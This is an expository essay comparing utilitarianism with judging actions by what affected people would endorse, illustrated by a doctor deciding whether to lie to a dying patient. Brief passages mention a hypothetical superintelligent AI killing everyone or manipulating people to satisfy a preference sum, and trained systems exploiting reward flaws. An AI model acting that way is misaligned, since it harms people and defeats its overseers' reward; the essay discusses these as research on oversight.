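# Judging an action by what the people affected would endorse, compared with utilitarianism

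## Two ways to decide what to do

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that results in the greatest total welfare, with everyone counting equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote the classic statements of the view in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A rival approach holds that the right action is the one the people affected would approve of if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Views of this kind have no settled name, so "the endorsement rule" here refers to all of them.

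The two methods often lead to the same decision, because most people want their lives to go well and approve of whatever helps. A case that Mill and Sidgwick both touch on shows where the methods might lead to different decisions. A doctor has a patient's scan, which shows a cancer that will kill her in about six months whatever anyone does. She feels well, suspects nothing, and asks whether the scan was clear. Her husband, who has seen the hospital's letter, begs the doctor to say that it was. The question is whether the doctor should tell her the truth, leaving aside the law and the hospital's rules.

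### The utilitarian rule

Write a for an action open to the doctor, and W_i(a) for the welfare that person i has in the world that follows from it. The utilitarian rule is:

choose the action a for which W_1(a) + W_2(a) + … + W_n(a) is greatest.

The sum includes everyone, but the doctor can leave out people whose lives go the same either way, because they add the same amount to each total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out that the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly wrong. An action can make most people happier and still lower the total, if the few who lose by it lose more in total than the many gain.

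Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. To a classic utilitarian, a past promise matters only because of what would happen if someone broke it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, among them that the total good matters rather than the average per person, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to another. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a critic can reject one and keep others. Someone who holds the endorsement rule may well accept that people count equally but reject a single measure of value.

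The classic utilitarians were less permissive about lying to the sick than their reputation suggests. Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, thought truthfulness enormously useful because so much of human well-being depends on people relying on each other's word. He allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill, but only if the concealment spares someone a great and undeserved evil and is possible only through denial. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, observed that most people would not hesitate to lie to an invalid if the truth might bring on a dangerous shock. He thought the only way to decide how far such lies may go was to weigh the gain from each one against the damage to mutual confidence.

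To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the patient will have 10 units of happiness in her remaining months if the doctor lies and 6 if the doctor tells her the truth. Her husband, who would have to keep up the pretence, will have 4 if the doctor lies and 5 if the doctor doesn't. Lying gives a total of 14 and the truth gives 11, so utilitarianism favours lying. Now suppose that word of the lie spreads, other patients stop believing good news, and they lose 4 units of happiness from worry. Their loss reduces the total for lying to 10, so the doctor should tell the truth. The patient's own view of the lie counts only so far as finding out would make her unhappy.

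### What counts as welfare

Those numbers stood for amounts of happiness, but a utilitarian can use a different measure of welfare. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. According to preference-based theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

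To a hedonist, the lie is not bad merely because it gives the patient a false belief. If she spends five happy months planning a retirement she will never have, those months are good for her. The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that makes its users falsely feel that they are seeing friends and winning prizes. Most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. The deceived patient is in a similar position, though a less extreme one, because her happiness also depends on a false belief.

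On a preference-based theory, if she wants not to be deluded, the lie frustrates that want even if she never discovers it. Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that people have intrinsic desires not to hold false beliefs, meaning that they want this for its own sake and not for what the truth will get them. If satisfying desires is even one component of welfare, then the false belief is itself a harm, in addition to any harm it goes on to cause. Their argument gives a utilitarian a direct reason against the lie, apart from its effects on public trust.

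A utilitarian whose objective list of goods includes knowledge can reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. But because the list counts knowledge as good for a patient whether or not she wants it, it oddly also gives the doctor a reason to tell a patient who has sincerely asked never to hear such news.

### The endorsement rule

For each person i whom the action affects, let E_i(a) be the verdict of that person's informed self on action a. The informed self is the version of the person who knows the relevant facts and reasons without error. A verdict is approval or disapproval, and it comes with a strength where strength can be measured. Write C for whatever method turns several verdicts into one decision. The endorsement rule is:

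choose the action that C selects, given the verdicts E_1(a), E_2(a), …, E_n(a) on each available action a.

Suppose the patient has not spoken to her brother for years. Her informed self, who knows about the cancer and how the next six months would go in either case, wants her to have the chance to reconcile with him, and rates telling the truth at +8 and lying at −8. Her husband, however well informed, wants to spare her, and rates lying at +2 and telling the truth at −2. Adding these strengths of endorsement gives +6 for the truth and −6 for the lie, so the doctor tells her. Counting each person's preference equally gives a tie. If any single objection is enough to rule an action out, both are ruled out. The husband favours the lie for his wife's sake, even though the pretence would make him less happy.

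None of this makes the endorsement rule a defence of honesty in disguise. Another patient's informed self might look at the same six months and say: let her have them without knowing. With that patient the endorsement rule may favour the lie, while Mill's worry about public trust still counts against it. (The other patients have informed selves too, and theirs may object.)

The idea has several ancestors. The best known is the golden rule: do unto others as you would have them do unto you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* also discusses a negative form, which forbids doing to others what you would not want done to you, and argues that in the cultures where the maxim arose, "others" mostly meant one's peers. Mill saw the complete spirit of utilitarian ethics in the golden rule. Cofnas (2022) disputes that link in *The Golden Rule*, which examines versions from five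 religious traditions and finds none that tells people to maximise the good impartially. A doctor who takes the golden rule literally imagines being the patient but consults the doctor's own wishes. George Bernard Shaw objected that other people's tastes may differ. Under the endorsement rule, the doctor would consult the patient's wishes instead.

The demand that the wishes be informed has a separate history. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, traces it from Mill and Sidgwick to Richard Brandt, John Rawls and R. M. Hare. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that imagining oneself in everyone's position leads to a form of utilitarianism. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, is among those who have re-examined the argument. Since the 2010s much of the discussion has moved online, often under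 the name of the golden rule, as in Christiano's (2014) blog post *The golden rule*. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay he later expanded, describes preference utilitarianism as basically the same as the golden rule.

Judging an action by what the people affected would endorse also descends from consent-based ethics, which goes back to Kant and has trouble with the doctor's problem. Kantians object to deception because its victim cannot possibly consent to it. Parfit (2002) replies that an unconscious patient cannot consent to life-saving surgery either, and nobody thinks the surgery is wrong. A Kantian can answer that the surgery patient merely happens to be unconscious, whereas deception by its nature rules out consent, because a person who knew about a lie in order to consent to it would no longer be deceived. Parfit's counterexample is a case he calls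 Deadly Knowledge, in which only a lie will keep someone from forming a true but dangerous belief about who committed a murder.

The endorsement rule avoids the difficulty by relying on a hypothetical version of the patient, who knows about the lie and judges it on behalf of the actual patient, who doesn't. This hypothetical approval may not have the moral force of real consent, because nobody has asked the actual patient.

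### Where the two rules can differ

The first difference is what people judge. W_i(a) measures how well a person's life goes in the world that follows the doctor's choice, while E_i(a) is the person's verdict on the choice itself. A patient could grant that she would have had a better six months without knowing the truth and still say that the doctor was wrong to lie to her. A utilitarian may try to account for that complaint by counting the lie as one of the bad things in the world that follows.

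The two methods also differ in whose standard they use. A utilitarian doctor applies one theory of welfare to every patient, even those who think it is false. The endorsement rule uses each person's own standard, corrected for factual errors.

How much this matters depends partly on what value is. Realists about value hold that claims about what is good are correct or incorrect by a standard independent of anyone's attitudes. Subjectivists hold that what is good or right for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, usually the ones she would have after informed reflection. A realist doctor who lies to the patient for her own good, against even her informed wishes, can at least claim that she is mistaken about what is good for her. A subjectivist doctor can't claim this, because the two simply disagree about how her last months should go, and the doctor is the one who has the scan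 results. Subjectivists therefore have an extra reason to like the endorsement rule. But a subjectivist may care about total happiness above everything else, and a realist may believe it is objectively true that people should act as those they affect would endorse.

A third difference is that the endorsement rule must specify when people's judgments count. Utilitarians argue over whether actual or foreseeable consequences decide what is right, but they don't have to choose a time at which someone judges the action. The patient may have told friends last year that she would never want to know, but her view may be different today, and may change again in the fifth month, when she has worked it out for herself. An action can also change who is there to judge it. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares summing the preferences of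 the people who exist in the resulting history with summing those of the people who exist at the time of decision. A superintelligent AI that maximised the first sum might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to please, or simply persuade the living to be content. The post suggests fixing the judges at the time of decision to avoid this.

The two rules also differ in how they combine people's answers. The utilitarian rule adds them, while the endorsement rule leaves C open, and the doctor's case has already given three results under three methods. Addition requires a common scale for scores such as the patient's 8 and her husband's 2, and philosophers still disagree about where one could come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can find out what one person prefers by asking what she would choose when her wants conflict, but that this does not show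 whether her preference is stronger than someone else's. Utilitarians also need a common scale, whichever theory of welfare they hold.

### Preference utilitarianism

Preference utilitarianism is a form of utilitarianism that measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. If P_i(a) is the degree to which the world that follows action a satisfies person i's preferences, the right action is the one for which P_1(a) + P_2(a) + … + P_n(a) is greatest. This rule relies on what people themselves want, as the endorsement rule does, but it maximises a total, as other forms of utilitarianism do.

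Tomasik imagines a universe with only two beings. Chris cares only about building domino towers, while Dorothy cares only about preventing them, and cares twice as much. Under preference utilitarianism, there should be no towers. This view differs from hedonism because it doesn't consider anyone's pleasure, but Chris still gets nothing, and his disagreement has no weight beyond being counted in the sum.

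Most versions of preference utilitarianism count informed preferences rather than whatever a person happens to want, since someone may want to drink a glass of acid, believing it is beer. These versions always pick the same action as the endorsement rule if E_i(a) is just the strength of person i's informed preference for the world that follows a, and C is addition. A defender of the endorsement rule who wants a distinct view therefore has to reject one of these two conditions. The patient who objects to the lie while conceding that it led to the better world would be a reason to reject the first, and Chris might be a reason to reject the second.

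Sobel proposes a form of consequentialism that is closer to endorsement. Under his "autonomy principle", each informed person has a share of moral weight and decides which of her concerns it should go to, knowing how it will combine with everyone else's. The patient could put all of hers on the reconciliation with her brother, or on saving a rain forest she will never see. Sobel acknowledges that although she chooses what others promote for her sake, the principle gives her no way to object to being taken into account in that way at all. He doubts that any sensible ethical theory could give her one.

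## Approving an act and ranking a world

Several philosophers think any plausible rule about acts, such as the endorsement rule, can be rewritten as a ranking of worlds like the one utilitarianism gives. They call this "consequentialising" the rule. If they are right, asking which act the patient would endorse is also asking which world is best, on an unusual view of what makes a world good.

### Turning a rule into a ranking

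In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which takes the features of an action that a theory treats as relevant and builds them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) gives much the same recipe and argues that it works on any plausible theory.

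Suppose the dying patient's husband is instead a good actor and enjoys the six months, so he has 6 units of happiness if the doctor lies and 5 if the doctor tells the truth. The patient still has 10 with the lie and 6 with the truth, and nobody else ever finds out. The lie now makes both of them happier, with a total of 16 units compared with 11 for the truth. Their informed selves give the same verdicts as before, so adding the verdicts still favours the truth.

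Consequentialising the endorsement rule starts with describing outcomes broadly enough to include the act. A classic utilitarian looks only at what the lie causes, such as a cheerful half-year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually include in the outcome everything that would be true if the agent did the act. The outcome then includes the fact that the doctor lied to her.

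Next, rank the outcomes so that the act the rule selects comes out on top. If w_a is the world that follows act a, let its value be the sum of the verdicts on a:

V(w_a) = E_1(a) + E_2(a) + … + E_n(a).

The truthful world gets +6 and the lying world gets −6. If the endorsement rule adds verdicts together, a doctor who brings about the world with the greatest V will always do what the rule recommends.

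A consequentialist might keep welfare in the ranking and subtract a penalty, d, for any lie that the deceived person would reject. The lying world is then worth 16 − d, so the doctor should tell the truth if d is more than 5. But a fixed penalty of 6 would not rule out a lie that raised total happiness by 7. To match the endorsement rule in every case, the penalty has to vary with people's verdicts.

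Neither ranking is utilitarian, because both can put a world with less welfare above a world with more. Rewriting the endorsement rule this way makes it at most a form of consequentialism. It becomes utilitarian only if the patient's objection to the lie is itself a loss of welfare for her.

Some rules also require the ranking to depend on who acts and when. Suppose the doctor's lie would stop two colleagues from telling similar lies to their own patients. If every lie is equally bad, one lie is better than two, and the doctor should lie. A rule that forbids the lie even then needs a ranking from the doctor's own position, with the doctor's lie ranked worse than the colleagues' two lies together. If the rule also forbids the doctor to lie today to avoid telling two lies next week, today's lie must rank worse than next week's two together. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*,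 notes that to capture an absolute ban on lying, each person would have to give infinite negative value to her own lies.

### Brown's limits

Brown argues that some theories cannot be recast as consequentialist, even on a generous definition of consequentialism. He lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise, so a consequentialist can rank worlds in any order, provided the same ranking applies to everyone and to every choice.

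Let A be the finite set of worlds that agent i can choose between, and let R_i(A) be the worlds in A that a theory permits i to bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds for which R_i(A) always consists of the top-ranked worlds in A. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** R_i(A) = R_j(A). Two people who face the same alternatives may bring about the same worlds.
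- **No moral dilemmas:** R_i(A) is never empty. There is always something the agent may do.
- **Dominance:** if A and B both contain x and y, and x is in R_i(A) but y is not, then y is not in R_i(B). Once y is wrong in a choice where x is right, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A single ranking clearly satisfies all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between pairs, counting y as at least as good as x if the theory permits y when x is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair. The ranking would be inconsistent if y were at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z were worse than x. If all three were available in such a case, Dominance would rule out z, because z is wrong when x is the only alternative. Dominance would also rule out y, because if y were right and z wrong here, z would be wrong in a choice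 between those two, but z is permitted in that choice. The same reasoning rules out x. None of the three options would then be right, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

The endorsement rule can break each of these conditions, depending on what people's verdicts are like and how the rule combines them.

Agent neutrality fails if people's verdicts depend on who is choosing. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen points out that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who makes it. Suppose that in one world a doctor lies to a patient, and in another two colleagues lie to their own patients. If the doctor chooses the first world, the patient's verdict is −8 and the colleagues' patients' verdicts are +3 each, for a total of −2. If the hospital's director chooses it, the patient resents it less, at −3, and the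 total is +3. If each person's verdict on the second world is the same number with the opposite sign, the doctor should choose the second world and the director the first, so no single ranking of the two worlds can give both results.

The usual response is to give each agent a separate ranking. Brown compares this to a race in which both runners aim to win, but a different result would count as success for each. He objects that no choice ever requires anyone to compare the world as ranked for the doctor with the world as ranked for the director. Many combined rankings therefore fit the theory equally well, and there is no such thing as "the good" for everyone to maximise. This counts against calling the theory consequentialist, but a doctor with a personal ranking would still know what to do. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown that value can be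 the same for everyone and still be consistent with constraints on what each agent may do.

If any single objection can block an act, the endorsement rule leaves the doctor with nothing permissible to do, which violates the ban on moral dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway, while Martin Peterson would allow circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Peterson's suggestion helps the doctor little, because there are only two options and each would have to outrank the other.

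Dominance fails if approval means finding something good enough. Brown's example is a theory that permits any world with at least 80 per cent of the welfare of the best one available. If the available worlds have welfare totals of 120, 100 and 80, the theory permits the first two and forbids the third. If a world with 60 replaces the one with 120, the world with 80 becomes permissible, even though the world with 100 is still available.

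Someone who thinks that different people's verdicts can't be compared may face the same problem. Brown considers a rule that forbids an act only if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Suppose three acts would give two people (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule forbids (1, 0) because of (2, 0), and permits the other two. If (2, 0) is removed, the rule permits (1, 0) as well, although (0, 1) is available in both cases.

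### The last apple

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) gives a simpler case of approval that depends on which options are available. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

A diner takes nothing when only one apple is left, but would take that apple if there were another. The other diners would presumably endorse both choices. But if taking nothing is right and taking the apple is wrong when there is only one, dominance implies that taking that apple is wrong whenever she could take nothing. A fixed ranking of "she eats this apple" and "she eats nothing" can't reproduce the diners' verdicts.

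A consequentialist can describe the worlds more finely, ranking "she takes one of two apples" first, "she takes nothing" second and "she takes the last apple" third. This handles the dinner case, but applying the method to every choice makes dominance trivial. If the description of each world includes everything else the agent could have done, no world appears in two different choices, and dominance can't fail because it only concerns worlds that two choices share. The ranking also no longer carries over from one choice to the next, so someone has to work out the right act first and adjust the ranking to fit. Brown admits that agent neutrality might lose its force in a similar way if we considered only choices that people could really face, since two people might never have an alternative in common, but he doesn't use this to defend consequentialising.

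Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the coarse descriptions and add a list of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of a set of options and an option that nobody may choose from that set. For the dinner, the only pair on the list forbids choosing y when the options are x and y. The guest then chooses the best remaining option, using an ordinary ranking in which having an apple is better than having none. One could use the endorsement rule in the same way, first removing the acts that the people affected would reject and then choosing among the rest by total welfare.

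In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because she learns something about her host from the offer. An informed self would have known this already, so its verdict on going to tea wouldn't change when the cocaine was offered. Extra information doesn't help with the apple, because the guest already knows all about the fruit, and whether it is polite to take the apple still depends on how much she leaves for others.

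### What redescription saves and costs

Consequentialising appeals to people mainly because it preserves the idea that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong. Many opponents of utilitarianism also find this idea compelling, and would like to keep it without the conclusions about lying and killing that utilitarians draw from it.

A ranking with numbers is also useful under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar, who consequentialises his own moral theory to apply decision theory to it. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the patient's informed self would rate the lie at −8 and a 30 per cent chance that the rating would be +8. The expected rating is −3.2. Adding her husband's +2 gives −1.2, so the doctor should still tell the truth, though by a smaller margin.

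One of the two drawbacks Schroeder identifies is that the values can be hard to believe in. A ranking that reproduces a strict ban on lying has to imply that a person's own lie today is many times worse than the same lie next week, or than someone else's, and few people think this.

The ranking may also lose the original theory's explanation. Under the endorsement rule, the lie is wrong because the patient would reject it, but in the rewritten version it is wrong because the world that contains it ranks low. Christopher Howard objects to this kind of explanation in the case of someone who refuses to kill one person to stop a gang from killing five. He thinks the refusal should come from respect for the person, while the consequentialised theory bases it on a self-indulgent preference for clean hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that respect for the victim can explain why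 the agent should prefer not to kill, which in turn explains why killing is wrong. This reply is coherent, but in the doctor's case it makes the ranking an extra step between the patient's objection and the wrongness of the lie, and a defender of the endorsement rule could leave that step out.

Dreier thinks these differences are only notational. On his view, two theories that always agree about what to do are like the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But utilitarianism can also be rewritten as a version of the endorsement rule, if we assume that well-informed people approve of exactly those acts that maximise total welfare. It would be odd to conclude from this that Bentham's theory was about approval.

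The two rules can differ even if the only thing that changes is what the patient's informed self would want. A second patient might be just as happy as the first, whether lied to or told the truth, but have an informed self who would rather not know. A utilitarian who measures welfare by happiness favours lying to both patients, while the endorsement rule favours lying only to the second. A ranking of worlds can match the endorsement rule here only if it takes into account what each patient's informed self would endorse.

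*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that even standard versions of Kantian and Aristotelian ethics can't be consequentialised.

### Integrity and decision procedures

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams raised a related worry about what utilitarianism does to a person's integrity, by which he meant her commitment to the projects and convictions that shape her life. His example is George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. George's family needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as one more source of satisfaction or distress, to be added up with everyone else's.

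In his other example, Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should do it, but objected that utilitarianism makes the answer too obvious, because it leaves out the fact that Jim would be the killer. On Williams's view, people have a special responsibility for what they do that they don't have for what they allow others to do.

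The endorsement rule doesn't avoid this objection. In Williams's story the captives, who are well informed and whose lives depend on what Jim does, beg him to accept the offer. Jim is horrified at the thought of shooting, but his verdict is one of twenty-one, so unless it gets special weight, the endorsement rule also requires him to shoot.

Utilitarians often reply that their principle is a criterion of rightness, a standard for what makes an act right, and need not be a decision procedure, a method for choosing what to do. Brown illustrates the difference with falling asleep, which is harder when people try to do it. Maximising the good may be similar, in which case utilitarians would recommend another method, such as following rules of thumb. George might do more good over his lifetime by sticking to his convictions than by recalculating whenever a job comes up.

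This is a good answer to the complaint that utilitarianism would turn people into calculators, but a weaker defence of what utilitarianism implies about George's choice. If the world would be better with him in the job, then on that view he acts wrongly by refusing, even if he is right to be the sort of person who refuses.

The endorsement rule needs the same distinction, since a doctor cannot directly check what a patient would endorse if informed. A doctor might have a policy of answering truthfully whenever a patient asks. A utilitarian could recommend this policy because it protects trust, and a defender of the endorsement rule could recommend it because most patients would approve. The two would still disagree about whether a particular lie was right.

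### Approval as a decision procedure

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, proposed a decision procedure that relies directly on approval. He imagined a machine called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such a machine "approval-directed" and contrasted it with one that pursues a goal. His procedure is narrower than the endorsement rule because it consults one overseer rather than everyone affected.

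Christiano advised Hugh to rate actions higher if he expects them to turn out better, so a utilitarian Hugh would rate actions by their expected welfare. The procedure would then differ from direct maximisation mainly when Hugh can't foresee what will happen. Christiano's example is chess. An ideal player makes moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them. Arthur might find a sacrifice that wins in thirty moves, but he won't play it if Hugh would consider it a blunder even after long thought. Arthur therefore makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them. An informed self doesn't have this limit, because by definition it knows how the game will go.

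Christiano also showed that a poorly chosen rating scale could make Arthur reckless. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could prevent this by judging the act on what Arthur knew, so that a crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur had good reason to think it safe. Or he could rate the outcomes, giving a fatal crossing a far lower rating than a needless detour.

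In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not for its later results. In their experiments, ordinary training produced systems that exploited flaws in the reward over several steps, and the new method largely prevented this.

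## What a person wants and what is good for them

Promoting someone's welfare can mean doing something they object to, even when they know all the facts. People care about things besides how well their own lives go, so what is best for someone may not be what they want. The endorsement rule judges an action by what the person would want, while most forms of utilitarianism judge it by what would be good for them.

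### Preferences and welfare levels

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two ways of scoring possible worlds. We can picture each as a table with a row for every person and a column for every world. The preference table shows how much an informed version of each person would like each world to come about, and the welfare table shows how good each world is for each person. In the notation used for the doctor's patient, the preference table contains P_i(a) and the welfare table contains W_i(a).

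The table of preferences and the table of welfare levels look similar, but a person's rows in the two would always match only if that person were entirely selfish. Suppose Bob wants his sister not to suffer, even if he would never hear about it. If she does suffer, his number in the table of preferences goes down, because the world is worse by his standards. His number in the table of welfare levels stays the same, because most people would not say that her suffering is bad for him.

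Working out what a person would want takes a different kind of knowledge from working out what is good for them. What they would want after reflection is roughly a question about their psychology, but their welfare depends on what they ought to want for their own sake. Carlsmith illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants only to fill the world with paperclips. To trade with Carlsmith or fight him, Clippy would need to know what he prefers and what he would give up to get it, but it would have no use for the idea of what is good for him.

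### The golden-rule test

Carlsmith proposes testing whether an action helps someone by asking if that person would wish the helper had acted otherwise. He has in mind recipients who are well informed and whose wishes are harmless or even admirable. He argues that every theory of welfare will sometimes fail this test unless it equates welfare with the satisfaction of all of a person's informed preferences.

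In one of Carlsmith's cases, you can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia by 5 per cent, though he will never see it. He asks for the utopia, and he will be angry if you send him on the cruise for his own sake. This is a problem for someone who wants to help Carlsmith in particular, but not for utilitarianism as a whole, since a utilitarian would also choose the utopia because of everyone who would live in it.

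His other case does pose a problem for utilitarianism. You can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give nine units to Sally and none to Bob. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally. Both would still want Sally to have the nine units after careful reflection. To put numbers on their preferences, suppose Sally's score is the pleasure she gets, and Bob's is 80 per cent of her pleasure plus 20 per cent of his own.

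| | Sally's pleasure | Bob's pleasure | Total pleasure | Sally's preference score | Bob's preference score | Total preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nine units to Sally | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

A utilitarian who measures welfare by pleasure gives Sally and Bob five units each, though neither of them prefers that outcome. The endorsement rule favours giving Sally nine units, whether it adds up their verdicts, counts how many people favour each option or lets either of them veto an option, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Sally's preference is stronger than Bob's.

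The hedonist might reply that Bob would enjoy hearing about Sally's good fortune. If this gave him more than one unit of pleasure, giving Sally nine units would produce the greater total and the disagreement would disappear. The case therefore works only if Bob wants Sally to have the pleasure but gets almost none himself from knowing she has it. This is unusual in a couple, but people often have wishes about events they will never hear of.

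A better reply is that the preference total counts Sally's pleasure twice, once because she wants it and again because Bob does. With these numbers, one extra unit for Sally adds 1.8 to the total, while a unit for a self-interested stranger whom nobody cares about would add only 1. Tomasik also worries about this kind of double counting. If everyone cared about everyone else, helping everyone would benefit each person mainly through its effects on other people. He suggests that this may seem strange only because most of us care mainly about ourselves. But someone who thinks that people count equally might still object to giving less weight to people nobody cares about.

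Preferences about other people's preferences can also be circular. Carlsmith mentions a city of saints, each of whom wants only whatever ranks highest once everyone's preferences are combined. Nobody has an independent preference, so the combined ranking is undefined. He compares such puzzles to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and doubts that they are a special problem for preference-based theories.

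The test is most useful when there is only one recipient or when, as with Sally and Bob, the recipients agree. If you split £100 equally between two selfish strangers, each will wish you had given them all of it, but that doesn't show that you did anything wrong.

An act fails a weaker version of the test only if the recipient would rather you had done nothing. Carlsmith imagines a boy called Billy, who wants an Xbox much more than a guide to wildflowers, but whose grandmother buys him the guide. Her gift fails the stronger test but passes the weaker one, because Billy prefers it to no present. Pushing Carlsmith into an experience machine and trapping him there would fail both tests, since he strongly objects, but he has met people who believe they ought to do it, side effects aside.

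The grandmother might say that the guide is objectively better for Billy. As with the doctor in the earlier discussion of realism, a subjectivist can't say this. Carlsmith compares the subjectivist helper to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees across America. A farmer who would rather have cherry trees gets apple trees anyway, only because Johnny likes planting them.

### The father who dies for his sons

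One way to pass the test every time is to say that whatever a person's informed self wants most is best for them. The two tables would then be identical. Overvold (1980) objected in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* that this would make self-sacrifice impossible.

To sacrifice yourself, you must act voluntarily, know what you are doing, and end up worse off than you could have been. Overvold's opponents hold that what is best for you is what you most want when you are fully informed. They also assume that when you act voluntarily, you do what you most want to do. If both claims are true, a voluntary and fully informed act can't leave you worse off than you could have been, so it can't be a self-sacrifice.

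Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he takes his own life and makes the death look like an accident. His sons complete their education and live happily. We can suppose that if he had lived, he would have felt guilty at times but had a long and satisfying life, and his sons would have done a little less well. He knows all this when he chooses. It seems obvious that he gave up something good for his sons, but if the informed choice is always best for the chooser, he gave up nothing.

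Many philosophers found Overvold's argument convincing, including Richard Brandt, whose theory it criticized. Amartya Sen had already objected in 1977 that equating what people choose with their interests makes everyone an egoist by definition.

The objection doesn't weaken the endorsement rule, because the father's verdict can count as what he endorses without implying that dying is good for him. The objection is also a reason to keep the two tables separate. His action doesn't automatically pass the endorsement rule, either. If his sons knew how the money was raised, they might well prefer having a father to having a degree.

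### Ranking lives and counting desires

*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) defends desire-based theories of welfare by distinguishing two ways of deciding which of a person's possible lives is best.

One way to decide which life is best for a person is to describe the possible lives and ask the person to rank them. The best life is the one they prefer, or would prefer if they were well informed. Overvold's objection works against this view, because the father prefers the life in which he dies, so the view counts that life as the best one for him.

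Heathwood favours counting the desires within each life instead. If D(L) is the value of life L for the person who lives it, then:

D(L) = the summed strength of the desires that come true in L − the summed strength of those that don't.

The relevant desires are those the person has in that life, including ones they don't have yet. The father's shorter life satisfies his wish to send his sons to college, but then he dies. In the longer life that wish goes unsatisfied, but he gets over the disappointment and has decades to want and get other things. The longer life can easily have more total desire satisfaction, so he can prefer the life that is worse for him.

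Heathwood argues that a well-informed person could prefer the life with less total desire satisfaction, because knowing what you will want is different from wanting it now, as when someone puts off going to the dentist. This doesn't happen only to weak-willed people. He imagines a good Samaritan who must choose between two lives. In one she lives in luxury, enjoys it, and doesn't mind that everyone else is miserable. In the other she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and by then she doesn't care that they do. She knows that the first life would satisfy more of her desires, but chooses the second out of benevolence.

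Counting desires also reduces the need to ask what a person would want if she were better informed. Suppose a cyclist wants to go for a ride, not knowing that it will rain. If the best option is the one she now prefers, then going out is best for her, which is clearly wrong. To avoid this result, someone who ranks options by preference has to ask what she would prefer if she knew about the rain. Counting desires requires only the ones she will actually have. In the rain she will badly want to be somewhere else, whereas at home she will only mildly wish she could ride, so staying in is better for her. Whoever advises her still needs to know the forecast, but that is much easier to find out than what an idealised version of her would think.

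The drawback of D(L) is that a person's opinion of her life as a whole does not settle how good that life is. Her opinion counts as one desire among many, and enough smaller desires can outweigh it. D(L) adds up gains and losses across the desires within a life and ranks the results, much as utilitarianism does across people. Heathwood accepts that this makes his theory less subjective than one that asks her to rank the lives.

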